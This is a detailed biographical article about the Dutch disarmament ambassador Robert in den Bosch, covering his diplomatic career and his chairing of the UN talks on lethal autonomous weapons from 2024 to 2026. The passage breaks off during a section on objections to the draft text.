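# Robert in den Bosch: Dutch diplomat, disarmament ambassador and chair of the UN talks on autonomous weapons

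## Career from 1986 to 2022, and the disarmament bodies in Geneva

Robert in den Bosch is a Dutch diplomat who joined the foreign ministry in 1986 and became the Netherlands' disarmament ambassador in Geneva on 1 September 2022. Outside diplomacy, he is known mainly for chairing the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) from 2024 to 2026. LAWS are, roughly, weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. The talks produced a consensus report in September 2026.

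### The bodies and their rules

The Conference on Disarmament (CD) is a 65-member body in Geneva for negotiating disarmament treaties. In *Meet the ambassador*, an interview from the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the CD, in den Bosch describes its members as the five nuclear weapons states and 60 others "of military significance". He credits the CD and its predecessors with the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation, biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear testing. All of those date from the 1990s or earlier. The next treaty in line would stop the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons, but for about 30 years the members have failed to agree even to start negotiating it. Pakistan has done much of the blocking, arguing that a halt to production would lock in India's larger stocks. The CD still meets for 24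 weeks a year, and in den Bosch defends it as a "deliberative body" where militarily important states talk.

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly in New York debates and votes on 60 to 70 disarmament resolutions a year. Every UN member state has a seat. The resolutions are not binding as a treaty is, but a majority can pass them over the objections of a minority, which is impossible in the CD. The Dutch ambassador to the CD also heads the delegation to the First Committee, according to the Permanent Representation's *About us* page, and so has to work under both sets of rules.

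States sometimes use one body to get around the other. In 1996 India objected to the nuclear test ban treaty in the CD, which was enough to block the text there. Australia then took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it, and India, which is one of them, has never signed.

The autonomous weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, called High Contracting Parties. The convention itself contains general provisions, while five separate protocols set out the prohibitions and restrictions. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind by wars. A state must accept at least two protocols to join, and the rest are optional.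 States can address a new kind of weapon by adding a protocol instead of negotiating a new treaty. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the favourite precedent of those who support rules on autonomous weapons, because it banned a weapon before any army had used it in war. The High Contracting Parties normally hold a Review Conference every five years to review the treaty and set future work.

One such conference, in December 2016, created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, after three years of informal meetings on the subject. The group first met in November 2017. Despite its name, its participants are government delegations rather than a panel of specialists, and any High Contracting Party can take part. The International Committee of the Red Cross and campaign groups attend as observers. The GGE can discuss, draft and recommend, but it cannot make law. The High Contracting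 Parties decide what to do with its work, including whether to open negotiations on a protocol.

Both the GGE and its parent body work by consensus, so a decision passes only if no member state objects. Consensus differs from a unanimous vote because a delegation that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent. Much of a chair's work is therefore finding wording that unhappy delegations won't object to. The rule gives the most leverage to the state that least wants an agreement, and it encourages wording that governments can interpret differently. It also applies to procedure, so a single delegation can hold up the mandate for the next year's talks as easily as an agreement on substance.

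Anti-personnel landmines illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of the consensus rule. In 1996 the CCW states could agree only on tighter restrictions. Governments that wanted a ban concluded one outside the CCW, in Ottawa, the following year, and in 2008 a similar group did the same for cluster munitions. Both treaties go much further than anything the CCW has produced on those weapons. But the United States, Russia and China have joined neither, and in den Bosch regrets in the interview that "many key countries" remain outside and that both kinds of weapon are causing casualties in Ukraine. All three powers belong to the CCW, as do India and Israel. In den Bosch would spend three years dealing with the dispute over consensus. Its defenders argue that a weaker rule which these states accept is worth more than a strong one which they ignore. Critics reply that the same states can use the CCW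 to block any rule.

### From Paramaribo to Bosnia, 1986–2002

The main source for his career is his official biography, the Permanent Representation's *Disarmament Ambassador Robert in den Bosch*. He was born in The Hague in 1960, studied Dutch and international law at Leiden University, and joined the Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 1986. His first posting was to the embassy in Paramaribo, the capital of Suriname, which was a Dutch colony until 1975. His next was to the embassy in Rome.

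The ministry then assigned him twice to its Security Policy Department in The Hague, where he dealt mainly with the Balkans. Between those assignments he worked in Brussels at the Dutch representation to NATO and to the Western European Union, a defence organisation of West European states whose functions the European Union later took over. The biography gives no dates for these jobs, but their place in the sequence suggests the 1990s, when the wars in the former Yugoslavia dominated European security and a Dutch battalion under UN command failed to protect the Bosnian enclave of Srebrenica. The biography gives no further details of his work on the Balkans.

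He then served in Bosnia from 2001 to 2002 as a political adviser in a crisis management operation. Such an adviser is a civilian, usually a diplomat, who sits on a military commander's staff and advises on local politics and the wishes of governments at home. The biography does not name the operation. The largest in the country at the time was NATO's Stabilisation Force, to which the Netherlands contributed from 1996 to 2004. *A Gentle Occupation* (ten Cate and Brocades Zaalberg, 2014) describes how the force kept the former warring parties apart by a robust display of military power, so that civilian organisations could rebuild the country.

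### Arms control in Vienna and a tour in Iraq, 2002–2007

In den Bosch took his first job in arms control in 2002, when he joined the Dutch representation to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in Vienna. The OSCE then had 55 member states across North America, Europe and Central Asia, and it too decides by consensus. Its arms control work consists largely of measures to make armed forces more transparent to one another. Governments exchange data on troops and equipment, announce large exercises and accept inspections. Diplomats working on arms control there negotiate these measures and monitor how other states carry them out.

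The biography describes him as "responsible for Arms Control Issues" for the whole period from 2002 to 2007. The OSCE's *Final List of Participants for the Annual Security Review Conference* (2003) lists him as a counsellor, a middle-to-senior diplomatic rank, and a colleague, Jos Schellaars, as head of arms control. The OSCE's *Final List of Participants for the Annual Security Review Conference* (2004) lists in den Bosch as counsellor and head of the arms control section. He therefore seems to have taken over the section between June 2003 and June 2004, having started as one of at least two counsellors in the delegation. An OSCE list for the ministerial meeting in Brussels in December 2006 still names him as a counsellor in the Dutch delegation.

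He arrived just before the Netherlands chaired the OSCE in 2003. In its annual report for that year, the OSCE called its political and military work "a renaissance", pointing to the first Annual Security Review Conference and new guidance on small arms. The Dutch and French also asked the OSCE's arms control forum to address the danger from old stockpiles of ammunition and explosives (OSCE, *Joint Dutch-French intervention on the initiative on surplus ammunitions stocks awaiting destruction*, 2003). Foreign ministers endorsed a document on the subject in Maastricht that December (OSCE, 2003). Neither source names in den Bosch, and his exact part in the initiative is unknown.

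His portfolio in Vienna covered some of the same subjects as his later one in Geneva. Chris Sanders, an earlier Dutch ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, spoke for the OSCE's chairmanship about the organisation's efforts against the spread of small arms, a subject the Dutch mission in Geneva still works on.

Larger arms control efforts went less well during these years. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped the number of tanks, artillery pieces and combat aircraft on the continent. States had signed an updated version in 1999, but NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia pulled its remaining troops out of Georgia and Moldova. In 2007, the year in den Bosch left Vienna, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty.

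The biography dates his second tour as a political adviser, in Iraq from 2004 to 2005, within his Vienna posting. It does not explain the overlap, but the Iraq tour was most likely a temporary secondment. The participant list places him at the conference in Vienna on 23 and 24 June 2004, which suggests that he left for Iraq in the second half of that year.

The main Dutch force in Iraq was in the southern province of Al Muthanna, where five battalions served in turn between July 2003 and March 2005. The Dutch government insisted that these troops were there to stabilise the province and were not part of the American and British occupation. Ten Cate and Brocades Zaalberg found this distinction almost impossible to maintain in practice, because the province had little public administration or policing and Dutch officers had formal orders to stay out of both.

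*Al Muthanna*, Lieutenant Colonel Matthijssen's account of commanding the fourth rotation from July to November 2004, suggests why a battalion would want a diplomat. When the occupation authority dissolved itself on 28 June, the Dutch force lost much of its information about Iraqi politics. From then on the commander depended on what Iraqi officials chose to tell him, and he believed the force could stay only with the population's consent. His enlarged staff included a legal adviser and a political adviser from the foreign ministry. In den Bosch may have served in Al Muthanna, but nothing confirms it. Matthijssen's list of staff posts does not name the political adviser, the index of *A Gentle Occupation* does not include in den Bosch, and his official biography says only "Iraq".

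### Kyiv, Tehran and NATO, 2007–2022

The official biography is again the only source for his posts over the next fifteen years, apart from a brief mention of the two most recent in the interview. He was deputy head of mission in Kyiv from 2007 to 2011 and in Tehran from 2011 to 2013. A deputy head of mission is the second-ranking diplomat in an embassy and runs it as chargé d'affaires when the ambassador is away. The Dutch embassy's *Contact embassy in Kyiv* page still describes this arrangement. The work is broader than security policy. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Behind the scenes at the Dutch embassy in Kyiv*, Esselien van Eerten, who later held the Kyiv post, describes normal embassy work as representing Dutch interests and strengthening relations with the host country.

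Ukraine's place between NATO and Russia was the main security question during his time in Kyiv. At their Bucharest summit in April 2008, NATO leaders declared that Ukraine would become a member but set no date. Two years later, under a new president, Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine adopted a policy of staying out of military blocs and extended the lease on Russia's naval base in Crimea to 2042.

In Tehran the issue was Iran's nuclear programme. In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency published evidence that Iran had worked on aspects of weapon design, and in 2012 the European Union imposed an oil embargo. Iran reached an interim agreement in November 2013 with six powers, which did not include the Netherlands. No source connects in den Bosch personally with any of these events in either country.

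In 2013 he returned to The Hague, where he worked outside his own ministry as head of the NATO desk at the Ministry of Defence until 2017. An office of this kind prepares the ministry's positions for alliance meetings. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 changed the agenda of those meetings. NATO members pledged that year to move towards spending two per cent of national income on defence, and in 2016 they agreed to station multinational battalions in Poland and the Baltic states.

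In 2017 he moved to Brussels as defence counsellor at the Dutch representation to NATO. Over the next five years, several of the remaining arms control agreements with Russia collapsed. In 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, accusing Russia of breaking it. By the end of 2021 both countries had also left the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In den Bosch took up his post in Geneva about six months later, and has described the change as a move from deterrence and defence to negotiation.

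In den Bosch spent most of this career on security policy, much of it working alongside soldiers and defence officials. He worked on NATO matters for nine consecutive years before 2022, and had earlier served at the alliance and in Bosnia and Iraq. He specialised in arms control for five years, less whatever time he spent in Iraq, and left that work fifteen years before he became disarmament ambassador. His job in Vienna gave him practice in negotiations where any one government could block a decision. The biography lists no chairmanship of a multilateral negotiation before Geneva and no earlier work on autonomous weapons.

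## Work as disarmament ambassador from September 2022

In den Bosch took over in Geneva from Robbert Jan Gabriëlse, who was still Permanent Representative in April 2022, according to the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Documents* page. As Permanent Representative to the CD, In den Bosch speaks for the Netherlands in that body, and as ambassador-at-large for disarmament affairs he does so wherever states discuss disarmament. He leads the Dutch delegations to the First Committee and to meetings on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Biological Weapons Convention. He also covers landmines, small arms, cyberspace and outer space. The Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Our team* page lists five other diplomats and a management assistant who support him.

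He took up the post just before the busiest weeks of the year. The Dutch delegation delivered seven statements in the First Committee between 12 and 27 October 2022, and a month later it spoke at the review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention.

In den Bosch argues that his own small team has more influence than its size suggests. In his interview with the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament, he says the Netherlands is one of only 12 countries with an ambassador who works on disarmament alone. Other countries' ambassadors also cover the UN institutions and other organisations in Geneva. He says delegations therefore turn to the 12 to organise meetings or chair committees, and that the 12 have more opportunity to put new subjects on the agenda. The interview is undated, but he mentions a recent request to chair the autonomous weapons talks,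 which places it around the winter of 2023–2024.

At NATO he had worked among allies. In Geneva he still meets with friendly governments first, usually at nine, when the EU or the wider Western Group coordinates before the official sessions open at ten. But in bodies that work by consensus, he also needs the consent of Russia, China and Iran. He describes the job by quoting Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary-general: "Arms control agreements are not made between friends. They are made between adversaries." The interview opens with a version of this line without Stoltenberg's name, so readers may mistake it for in den Bosch's own.

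Most of his public statements since 2022 are speeches setting out Dutch government policy. They are good evidence of what the Netherlands wanted and when he spoke for it, but they show little about how far he shaped the policy himself.

### The Conference on Disarmament and the Dutch presidency

In den Bosch was still defending the CD in May 2023. He told its members in the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Conference on Disarmament at the thematic debate* (2023) that it had "more than ever, a key role to play", and he looked forward to a retreat in Montreux on ways to revive it.

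The Dutch tone had hardened by October 2025, when in den Bosch gave his opening speech to the First Committee, the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80* general statement. He said that the CD had negotiated "zero new agreements, treaties or conventions" in 30 years, and that the time had come to consider whether its resources were still in proportion to its output. He wanted all the UN's disarmament bodies, including the First Committee itself, to be reviewed as part of UN80, the reform programme that the UN launched in its eightieth year. Such a review would traditionally take place at a special session of the General Assembly on disarmament, because the first one, in 1978, set up the present system. States have failed for decades to convene a fourth, and in den Bosch saw no need to wait for it.

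He blamed the deadlock on governments' habit of trying to settle every issue before negotiations start, for fear of a result they do not completely like. The fissile material treaty is a good example. Pakistan wants an assurance in advance that the talks will cover existing stocks, while most Western governments would start the talks first and argue about stocks during them.

The Netherlands went further at the same session, in an explanation of vote on behalf of itself and seven other countries: Belgium, Canada, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Lithuania and Sweden. The text does not identify the speaker. The eight countries refused to support the annual resolution on the CD's report because, they said, it glossed over another year of failure. The CD had set up five subsidiary bodies, which met informally from February to August. According to the Conference on Disarmament report for 2025, the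 nuclear disarmament body's draft went through five revisions. Members did not adopt a report from any of the five bodies.

The eight countries also objected to the exclusion of observers. States outside the CD can ask to follow its work, but members must admit them by consensus. Sixteen states failed to get in that year, fifteen of them because a single member, which the eight did not name, had blocked them. All sixteen contribute to the CD's costs. The Netherlands and its partners accused a few members of turning the consensus rule into "a de facto veto power".

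A few months later, the Netherlands' turn to preside came. Six members hold the presidency each year in alphabetical order, for four working weeks each, so each member presides about once every eleven years. AZERTAC's *Mongolia chairs the conference on disarmament* (2026) gives the Dutch dates as 16 to 27 March and 11 to 22 May, on either side of the spring recess. A president can convene debates and consult members about a programme of work, but cannot override an objection.

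On 24 March the president held a debate on whether to review the CD's membership, according to an Iranian diplomat's speech, *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza DEHGHANI before the Plenary of the Conference* (Dehghani, 2026). Dehghani thanked "Mr. President" for convening the meeting but did not name him. The president was very probably in den Bosch, because a country's permanent representative normally presides. The subject also fits the Dutch complaint five months earlier about excluded states.

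Dehghani was unenthusiastic. He accepted that the rules allow members to review the membership from time to time, but noted that they also require consensus. He argued that the deadlock comes from a lack of political will and from double standards, and would persist whether the CD had 65 members or more. He also said that some observers had used the CD to accuse other participants. His main argument has some force, because existing members would keep their veto if new ones were admitted. But the eight countries had objected to the exclusion of observers mainly because it was unfair to states that wanted to contribute and were helping to pay.

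The second two weeks of the Dutch turn in the chair in Geneva coincided with the last two weeks of the NPT Review Conference in New York, where in den Bosch had spoken around the end of April. No source records who took the chair in May.

### Nuclear weapons

The NPT recognises five nuclear weapons states and obliges them, under Article VI, to pursue disarmament in good faith. The other parties have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The Netherlands favours gradual steps, partly because its air force has a nuclear role in NATO, using American bombs. In 2017 the Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part in negotiating a treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, and it voted against the final text.

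On 17 October 2025, in den Bosch delivered the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80* statement on nuclear weapons, in which he accused Russia of routinely threatening to use nuclear weapons while waging war on a state that has none. He deplored Russia's withdrawal of its ratification of the test ban treaty and its "so-called suspension" of New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. He called on China to reverse the growth of its arsenal, and on Iran to account for its highly enriched uranium and cooperate fully with international inspectors.

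The Dutch request for a successor to New START changed over the following months. At the spring 2025 preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, in den Bosch had used the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *NPT* statement to ask Russia and the United States to negotiate one. He had separately urged China to join two-way or three-way arms control talks. New START expired in February 2026. In the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *NPT Review Conference* statement to the committee on disarmament, he called on all three countries to negotiate the successor together. The new request is harder to satisfy because China has long refused three-way talks, arguing that the two larger powers should cut first. But a treaty between Russia and the United States alone would not limit China's growing arsenal.

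That speech is undated, but he described it as an addition to the EU's, and the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) to the same committee is dated 30 April. He also asked the conference to work out steps towards opening negotiations on the fissile material treaty. In the meantime, he wanted every state with nuclear weapons to stop producing the material immediately. Each government could decide on such a moratorium without the CD, but it would be easier to abandon than a treaty and would involve no inspections.

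Besides In den Bosch, the Dutch speakers at the conference included Marcel de Vink, a more senior official from the foreign ministry in The Hague, who gave the general statement. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the conference president announced on 22 May that consensus on an eight-page draft was out of reach. It attributes the failure to disputes among a handful of states, including Iran and the United States, which had been at war that spring. The two previous review conferences, in 2015 and 2022, had also ended without an agreed document.

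### Landmines and cluster munitions

The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, which the major military powers never joined, had begun to lose members by 2025. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munitions treaty that March, and then Lithuania, Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they argued that they might need the weapons to defend themselves.

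On 23 October 2025, in the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80* statement on conventional weapons, in den Bosch said that his country regretted the withdrawals but acknowledged the circumstances in which these countries "felt compelled" to withdraw. This mild criticism reflects a difficulty for the Dutch, whose NATO allies were abandoning treaties that the Netherlands still promotes. He said the Netherlands would remain in both treaties and spend nearly 80 million dollars on clearing mines between 2025 and 2030.

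He told the committee that children made up 42 per cent of the casualties from cluster munition remnants in 2024. He condemned the use of either weapon "by any actor" but singled out Russia for using them widely and indiscriminately in Ukraine. He did not mention that Ukraine has also fired cluster munitions, including American ones since 2023.

### Biological weapons and cyberspace

The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapon but, unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, has no inspectors. Negotiations to give it a verification system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Verification is difficult because the same laboratories and equipment can be used for vaccine research or a weapons programme, and a small culture can grow into a dangerous quantity within days.

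In 2022, during in den Bosch's first months in the post, the Netherlands and Canada proposed a working group to strengthen the convention, and the review conference set one up that December. By the time of the interview, the Netherlands and Mexico were facilitating the group's talks on compliance and verification, the subject on which the earlier negotiations had failed. In den Bosch attributes this work to the two countries and does not specify his own part. He spoke for the Netherlands on chemical weapons in the First Committee on 18 October 2023, according to the UN's record (in den Bosch, 2023). Two years later Bas Blaauw, a first secretary on his team, delivered the Kingdom of the Netherlands' statement on biological and chemical weapons, *UNGA 1C80*.

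The Dutch worked with France on a "programme of action" for cyberspace, a proposed permanent UN forum where governments would discuss how states should behave online and help one another apply the agreed norms. Until then the UN had relied on temporary groups, and states had to negotiate a new mandate for each one. In den Bosch counts the First Committee's broad support for a resolution on the programme among his team's successes.

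The last temporary group adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025, Kim van der Sluis of the Dutch mission told the First Committee in the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80* statement. The report provided for a permanent mechanism, so the Franco-Dutch plan achieved its central aim, although the mechanism has a different name.

### Artificial intelligence in the military domain

The Netherlands also has a leading role in UN discussions of military AI, which are separate from the autonomous weapons talks that in den Bosch chaired. In 2023 it hosted the first international summit on the responsible military use of AI in The Hague, together with South Korea. In 2024 the two countries submitted the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which passed by a large majority. In den Bosch delivered the Dutch general statement in the First Committee that October. A year later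 he announced a follow-up resolution and proposed a three-day informal exchange of views in 2026, based on a report by the UN secretary-general. He publicly advocated the initiative in these speeches, but no source identifies him as the author of either resolution.

Military AI is a much broader subject than LAWS and includes software that plans supply routes, sorts intelligence or advises a commander. In his 2025 speech, in den Bosch said that AI can protect soldiers and improve precision, but that it can also lead to bad decisions and repeat errors on a large scale. A program that recommends targets raises questions about military AI, but it is not a LAWS in the usual sense if an officer decides whether to attack them. A weapon can also select and engage targets without AI, by following simple sensor rules. The rules of procedure for the two subjects differ too, since the General Assembly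 can adopt a resolution on military AI without consensus.

Discussions on military AI took place at the UN in 2026 and were probably the exchange that in den Bosch had proposed. In July, *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) described them as a new forum for global governance and international norms. ABC News reported that the UN was launching a further initiative on the military uses of AI in October (*New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026).

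### His position in late 2026

It is uncertain whether in den Bosch was still disarmament ambassador at the end of 2026. The latest datable document giving his full title is the speech to the NPT Review Conference, from about 30 April. On 6 September The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reported that the "Dutch chair" welcomed the outcome of the autonomous weapons talks, but this does not establish that he was still ambassador. The mission's undated team page lists him as ambassador. He completed four years in Geneva on 1 September 2026, a normal term for a Dutch diplomat, so a change around that time would be routine. No source names a successor.

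## Selection and work as chair of the autonomous weapons talks

### The 2023 mandate and the choice of chair

In den Bosch had been in Geneva for just over a year when the CCW's member states met there from 15 to 17 November 2023 to decide what the expert group on autonomous weapons should do next. They spent the first day arguing over whether observers such as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) could speak in formal sessions. Russia rejected every compromise, so the whole meeting took place informally, as Varella and Acheson reported in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (2023) for Reaching Critical Will, a campaign group that monitors the talks. Delegates negotiated the expert group's mandate behind closed doors and partly after hours, when the lights reportedly went out because of the UN's energy-saving measures.

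In his interview with the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament, in den Bosch describes what was almost certainly the same evening. The sound system stopped because the technician had gone home, the lights went out in the rest of the building, and the presentation screen began to retract. Delegates photographed the screen with their phones so they could keep negotiating.

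According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2023), the group's task was to agree by consensus on "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with other possible measures. An instrument could be a binding treaty or a political declaration, so both supporters and opponents of a treaty could accept the task. The group would meet for ten days a year, preferably finish before the end of 2025, and report to the Review Conference in November 2026.

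Varella and Acheson thought the "heavily caveated" wording gave only an illusion of moving towards negotiations. Pakistan, which also wants a binding treaty, was more positive. Its delegate later told the group that this mandate was very different from all the earlier ones.

The previous chair was Flavio Soares Damico, Brazil's representative to the CD. Regional groups of states usually take turns nominating the chairs of CCW meetings. The other members then endorse the nominee, sometimes by a written procedure in which silence counts as agreement. A group can give up its turn, as the Non-Aligned Movement did for the November 2023 meeting, and the Western group nominated an Argentine ambassador instead.

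The states decided that a representative of the Eastern European Group would chair the autonomous weapons talks from 2024. The Netherlands belongs to the Western group, so the Eastern Europeans presumably gave up their turn. It is unclear how the post passed to in den Bosch, who says only that he "was recently asked" to take it and considered it a big honour. There may have been little competition for such jobs. In September 2025, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), none of the three regional groups could find anyone to chair that year's annual CCW meeting. A Ugandan diplomat eventually chaired it, on the understanding that it would last one day.

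### How he ran the talks

In den Bosch had 30 days of formal meetings over three years, in six sessions of five days each. Unlike under earlier chairs, the group did not have to agree on a report every year, which left more time for substance, as he explained in *GGE LAWS Briefing UN Disarmament Commission*. After each session he could publish a summary under his own authority.

He began by consulting governments informally and sending them a list of questions about definitions, how existing law applies, and ways to reduce risks. He compiled the answers before the first session in March 2024 and put summaries on a screen for delegates to discuss. In May and June he held three online consultations with member states. He also circulated background papers on the existing CCW protocols and on international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought.

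He wrote a draft only after that. The first rolling text is dated 26 July 2024, and the group went through it at its second session that August. His *Chair's summary* (2024) records that he presented it on the understanding that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". A delegation could therefore accept a sentence provisionally and withdraw its consent if it disliked the rest.

By November 2024 the draft had five numbered boxes. Box I described which weapons count as LAWS, and Box II set out how international humanitarian law applies to them. Box III contained the main rules, a ban on weapons that no one could use lawfully and limits on all the others, which delegates call a two-tier approach. Box IV covered precautions such as testing and legal reviews, and Box V covered accountability. In den Bosch intended to revise the text after every session. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*,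 his May 2025 briefing in New York, he called it his "best guess" at what the elements could look like. Diplomats from Australia, Brazil, the Philippines and Switzerland served as "Friends of the Chair" and consulted delegations and their capitals on his behalf.

Between sessions he also wrote papers on disputed terms. The most important term was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", his phrase for the human involvement needed to keep the use of a weapon lawful. In a 2025 paper he asked whether a person must control the weapon directly or whether indirect control, including decisions made before the weapon selects a target, could be enough. In New York he asked whether taking a device out of its box counts as human intervention. "Probably not," he said, "but where exactly do we draw the line". Human Rights Watch (2025) agreed that absolute human control is unnecessary, but replied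 that his questions were difficult to answer without an explanation of "direct" and "indirect".

Campaign groups had less access than they wanted. On 6 June 2024, in den Bosch consulted observers separately from member states. *Report of the Informal Consultation with Observers to the CCW* (Varella, 2024) records that the ICRC and two campaign groups pointed out at the meeting that this departed from earlier practice. Reaching Critical Will reported that Human Rights Watch was still complaining about the separation that November, and that Ireland and Mexico asked for a more inclusive process. In his interview, in den Bosch says he is committed to involving civil society but that not all delegations agree on the need for it. Russia's objections in 2023 suggest that joint consultations might have provoked another procedural dispute.

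He also addressed the states outside the CCW, about a third of the UN's membership. On 12 May 2025 he briefed General Assembly consultations on LAWS in New York, and on 23 October he spoke at a Dutch side event during the First Committee, according to the *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025) from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. He invited these states to attend the Geneva talks as observers or to join the convention. The briefings also kept the Geneva talks visible in New York, where many campaigners wanted to move the subject.

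### Box I and the word "identify"

Box I determines which weapons the rest of the text covers, and the group spent much of its time on it. In den Bosch repeatedly changed its central sentence.

| Draft | What the weapon can do to a target | Whose intervention is absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 July 2024 | "select and engage" | "a human operator" |
| 26 November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" | "a human user" |
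| Last version before December 2025 | select and engage | a human user |
| 18 December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage" | "a human operator" |

At the August 2024 session, some delegations proposed adding "identify". The November draft, which Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025) quotes, included the word but left it unclear whether a weapon had to perform all three functions. Delegates argued about this on 3 March 2025, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025).

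Israel, Singapore and South Korea wanted to require all three functions. Israel's delegate gave the example of a homing missile. A soldier chooses a target and fires, and the missile then recognises a signal from the target and steers towards it. If identifying and engaging were enough, this missile would count as a LAWS, although a human chose the target and armies have used such weapons for decades.

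The ICRC had the opposite worry. It understood "identify" as drawing up a general profile of the targets to attack, and "select" as matching a particular person or object to that profile. If an officer loaded the profile of a certain tank into a drone, which then searched an area and struck any vehicle that fit, the ICRC would say a human had done the identifying. The drone would then fall outside the rules if a LAWS had to perform all three functions itself, even though nobody had chosen the vehicle it hit. Sierra Leone shared this concern and said that Ireland, Brazil, Mexico and Switzerland had raised it too.

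Part of the disagreement was about vocabulary. Israel used "identify" for what a missile's sensor does in flight, while the ICRC used it for work that people may do long before an attack. The ICRC also read the November wording as requiring both selection and engagement, which would already have excluded Israel's missile. But the wording also had practical consequences, because a narrower Box I would leave more weapons outside every rule in the text. In den Bosch told states in New York that whether to include existing defensive systems was one of the controversial points.

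He issued further versions of Box I on 5 March, 12 May, and 3 and 4 September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. On 5 September, the last day of that year's second session, he added a note on the weapons' "critical functions". By then the draft no longer contained the word "identify", as Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) shows. It reports that in den Bosch told observers at an online meeting that his December draft had restored the word.

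The December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), combined the two positions. Israel and its supporters got a list of three functions with no "or". For the other side, in den Bosch added a subparagraph under which a weapon still counts as a LAWS if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". This would probably cover the tank-hunting drone, since loading a profile is a way of setting parameters. A few observers told him in January 2026 that this was not enough. A government could still argue that an analyst who identifies targets has done more than set parameters.

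He handled the word "lethal" in a similar way. Many delegations wanted to delete it because the law also protects people from injury and civilian property from damage. India, Israel and the United States wanted to keep it, and Israel warned that including non-lethal force could draw the group into matters such as policing. In December he kept the word, removed a definition of it, and added that a weapon is not exempt merely because someone can use it without killing. He also left open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", so governments could continue to seek exemptions for particular weapons.

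### Support for negotiations and the March 2026 session

On 5 September 2025, 42 states declared the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and said they were ready to begin negotiating within the CCW. They repeated this in the United Nations' *Working paper* (2025) that November. They also considered the text good enough, as it stood, to fulfil the group's mandate, and proposed leaving remaining disputes to the negotiations. The 42 included France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Pakistan, but not the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel or the United Kingdom, any one of which could prevent negotiations from starting under the consensus rule.

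Support for the call had grown to more than 70 states by the end of the next session, on 6 March 2026, after a group of African countries joined, according to *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026). At that session, In den Bosch skipped the usual general speeches and took delegates straight to the text. They went through all five boxes in three days, and on the Wednesday night he gave them new versions of the first three.

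The United States then rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations objected that this was too weak. An officer could act in good faith and with care while having little practical ability to stop a weapon. Despite this dispute, Austria's delegate felt the session had produced a breakthrough on one major issue and half of one on another.

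On the last afternoon, in den Bosch said he would put the agreed elements either in the conclusions of the final report or in an annex, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He would not include recommendations about what should happen after September, which the Review Conference could decide. This kept the argument over a treaty out of the group's last five days, but it meant that the group would not propose negotiations. Russia supported the plan and asked for a draft by early June so that its ministries could study it. Pakistan would have preferred clear recommendations if delegates could agree on them.

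Pakistan's delegate also wanted to avoid a repeat of 2023, when delegates were asked late at night whether they could live with each passage and ended up deleting almost everything. In den Bosch replied that he would "personally see it as a failure" if the group could report only that it had had a good discussion. He promised to consult more often than before, because he had only one chance left to revise the whole text. He issued the next draft in June, and it was before the group when the final session opened on 31 August.

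### Objections to the text

Campaign groups doubted from the start that the CCW could produce strong rules. Article 36 predicted in its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) that states would weaken the text, and urged them to negotiate a treaty in a forum where no government could block it. By February 2025 the group thought the draft was improving.

The prediction was partly right. The July 2024 draft prohibited weapons "that operate without appropriate control or human judgement" and said that states "must" ensure such control. The December 2025 draft called human judgement and control "needed" and said that states "should" ensure them, but had no separate ban on weapons that lack them. In den Bosch also removed a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A few delegations had questioned these terms in 2024 because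 they are not part of existing humanitarian law.

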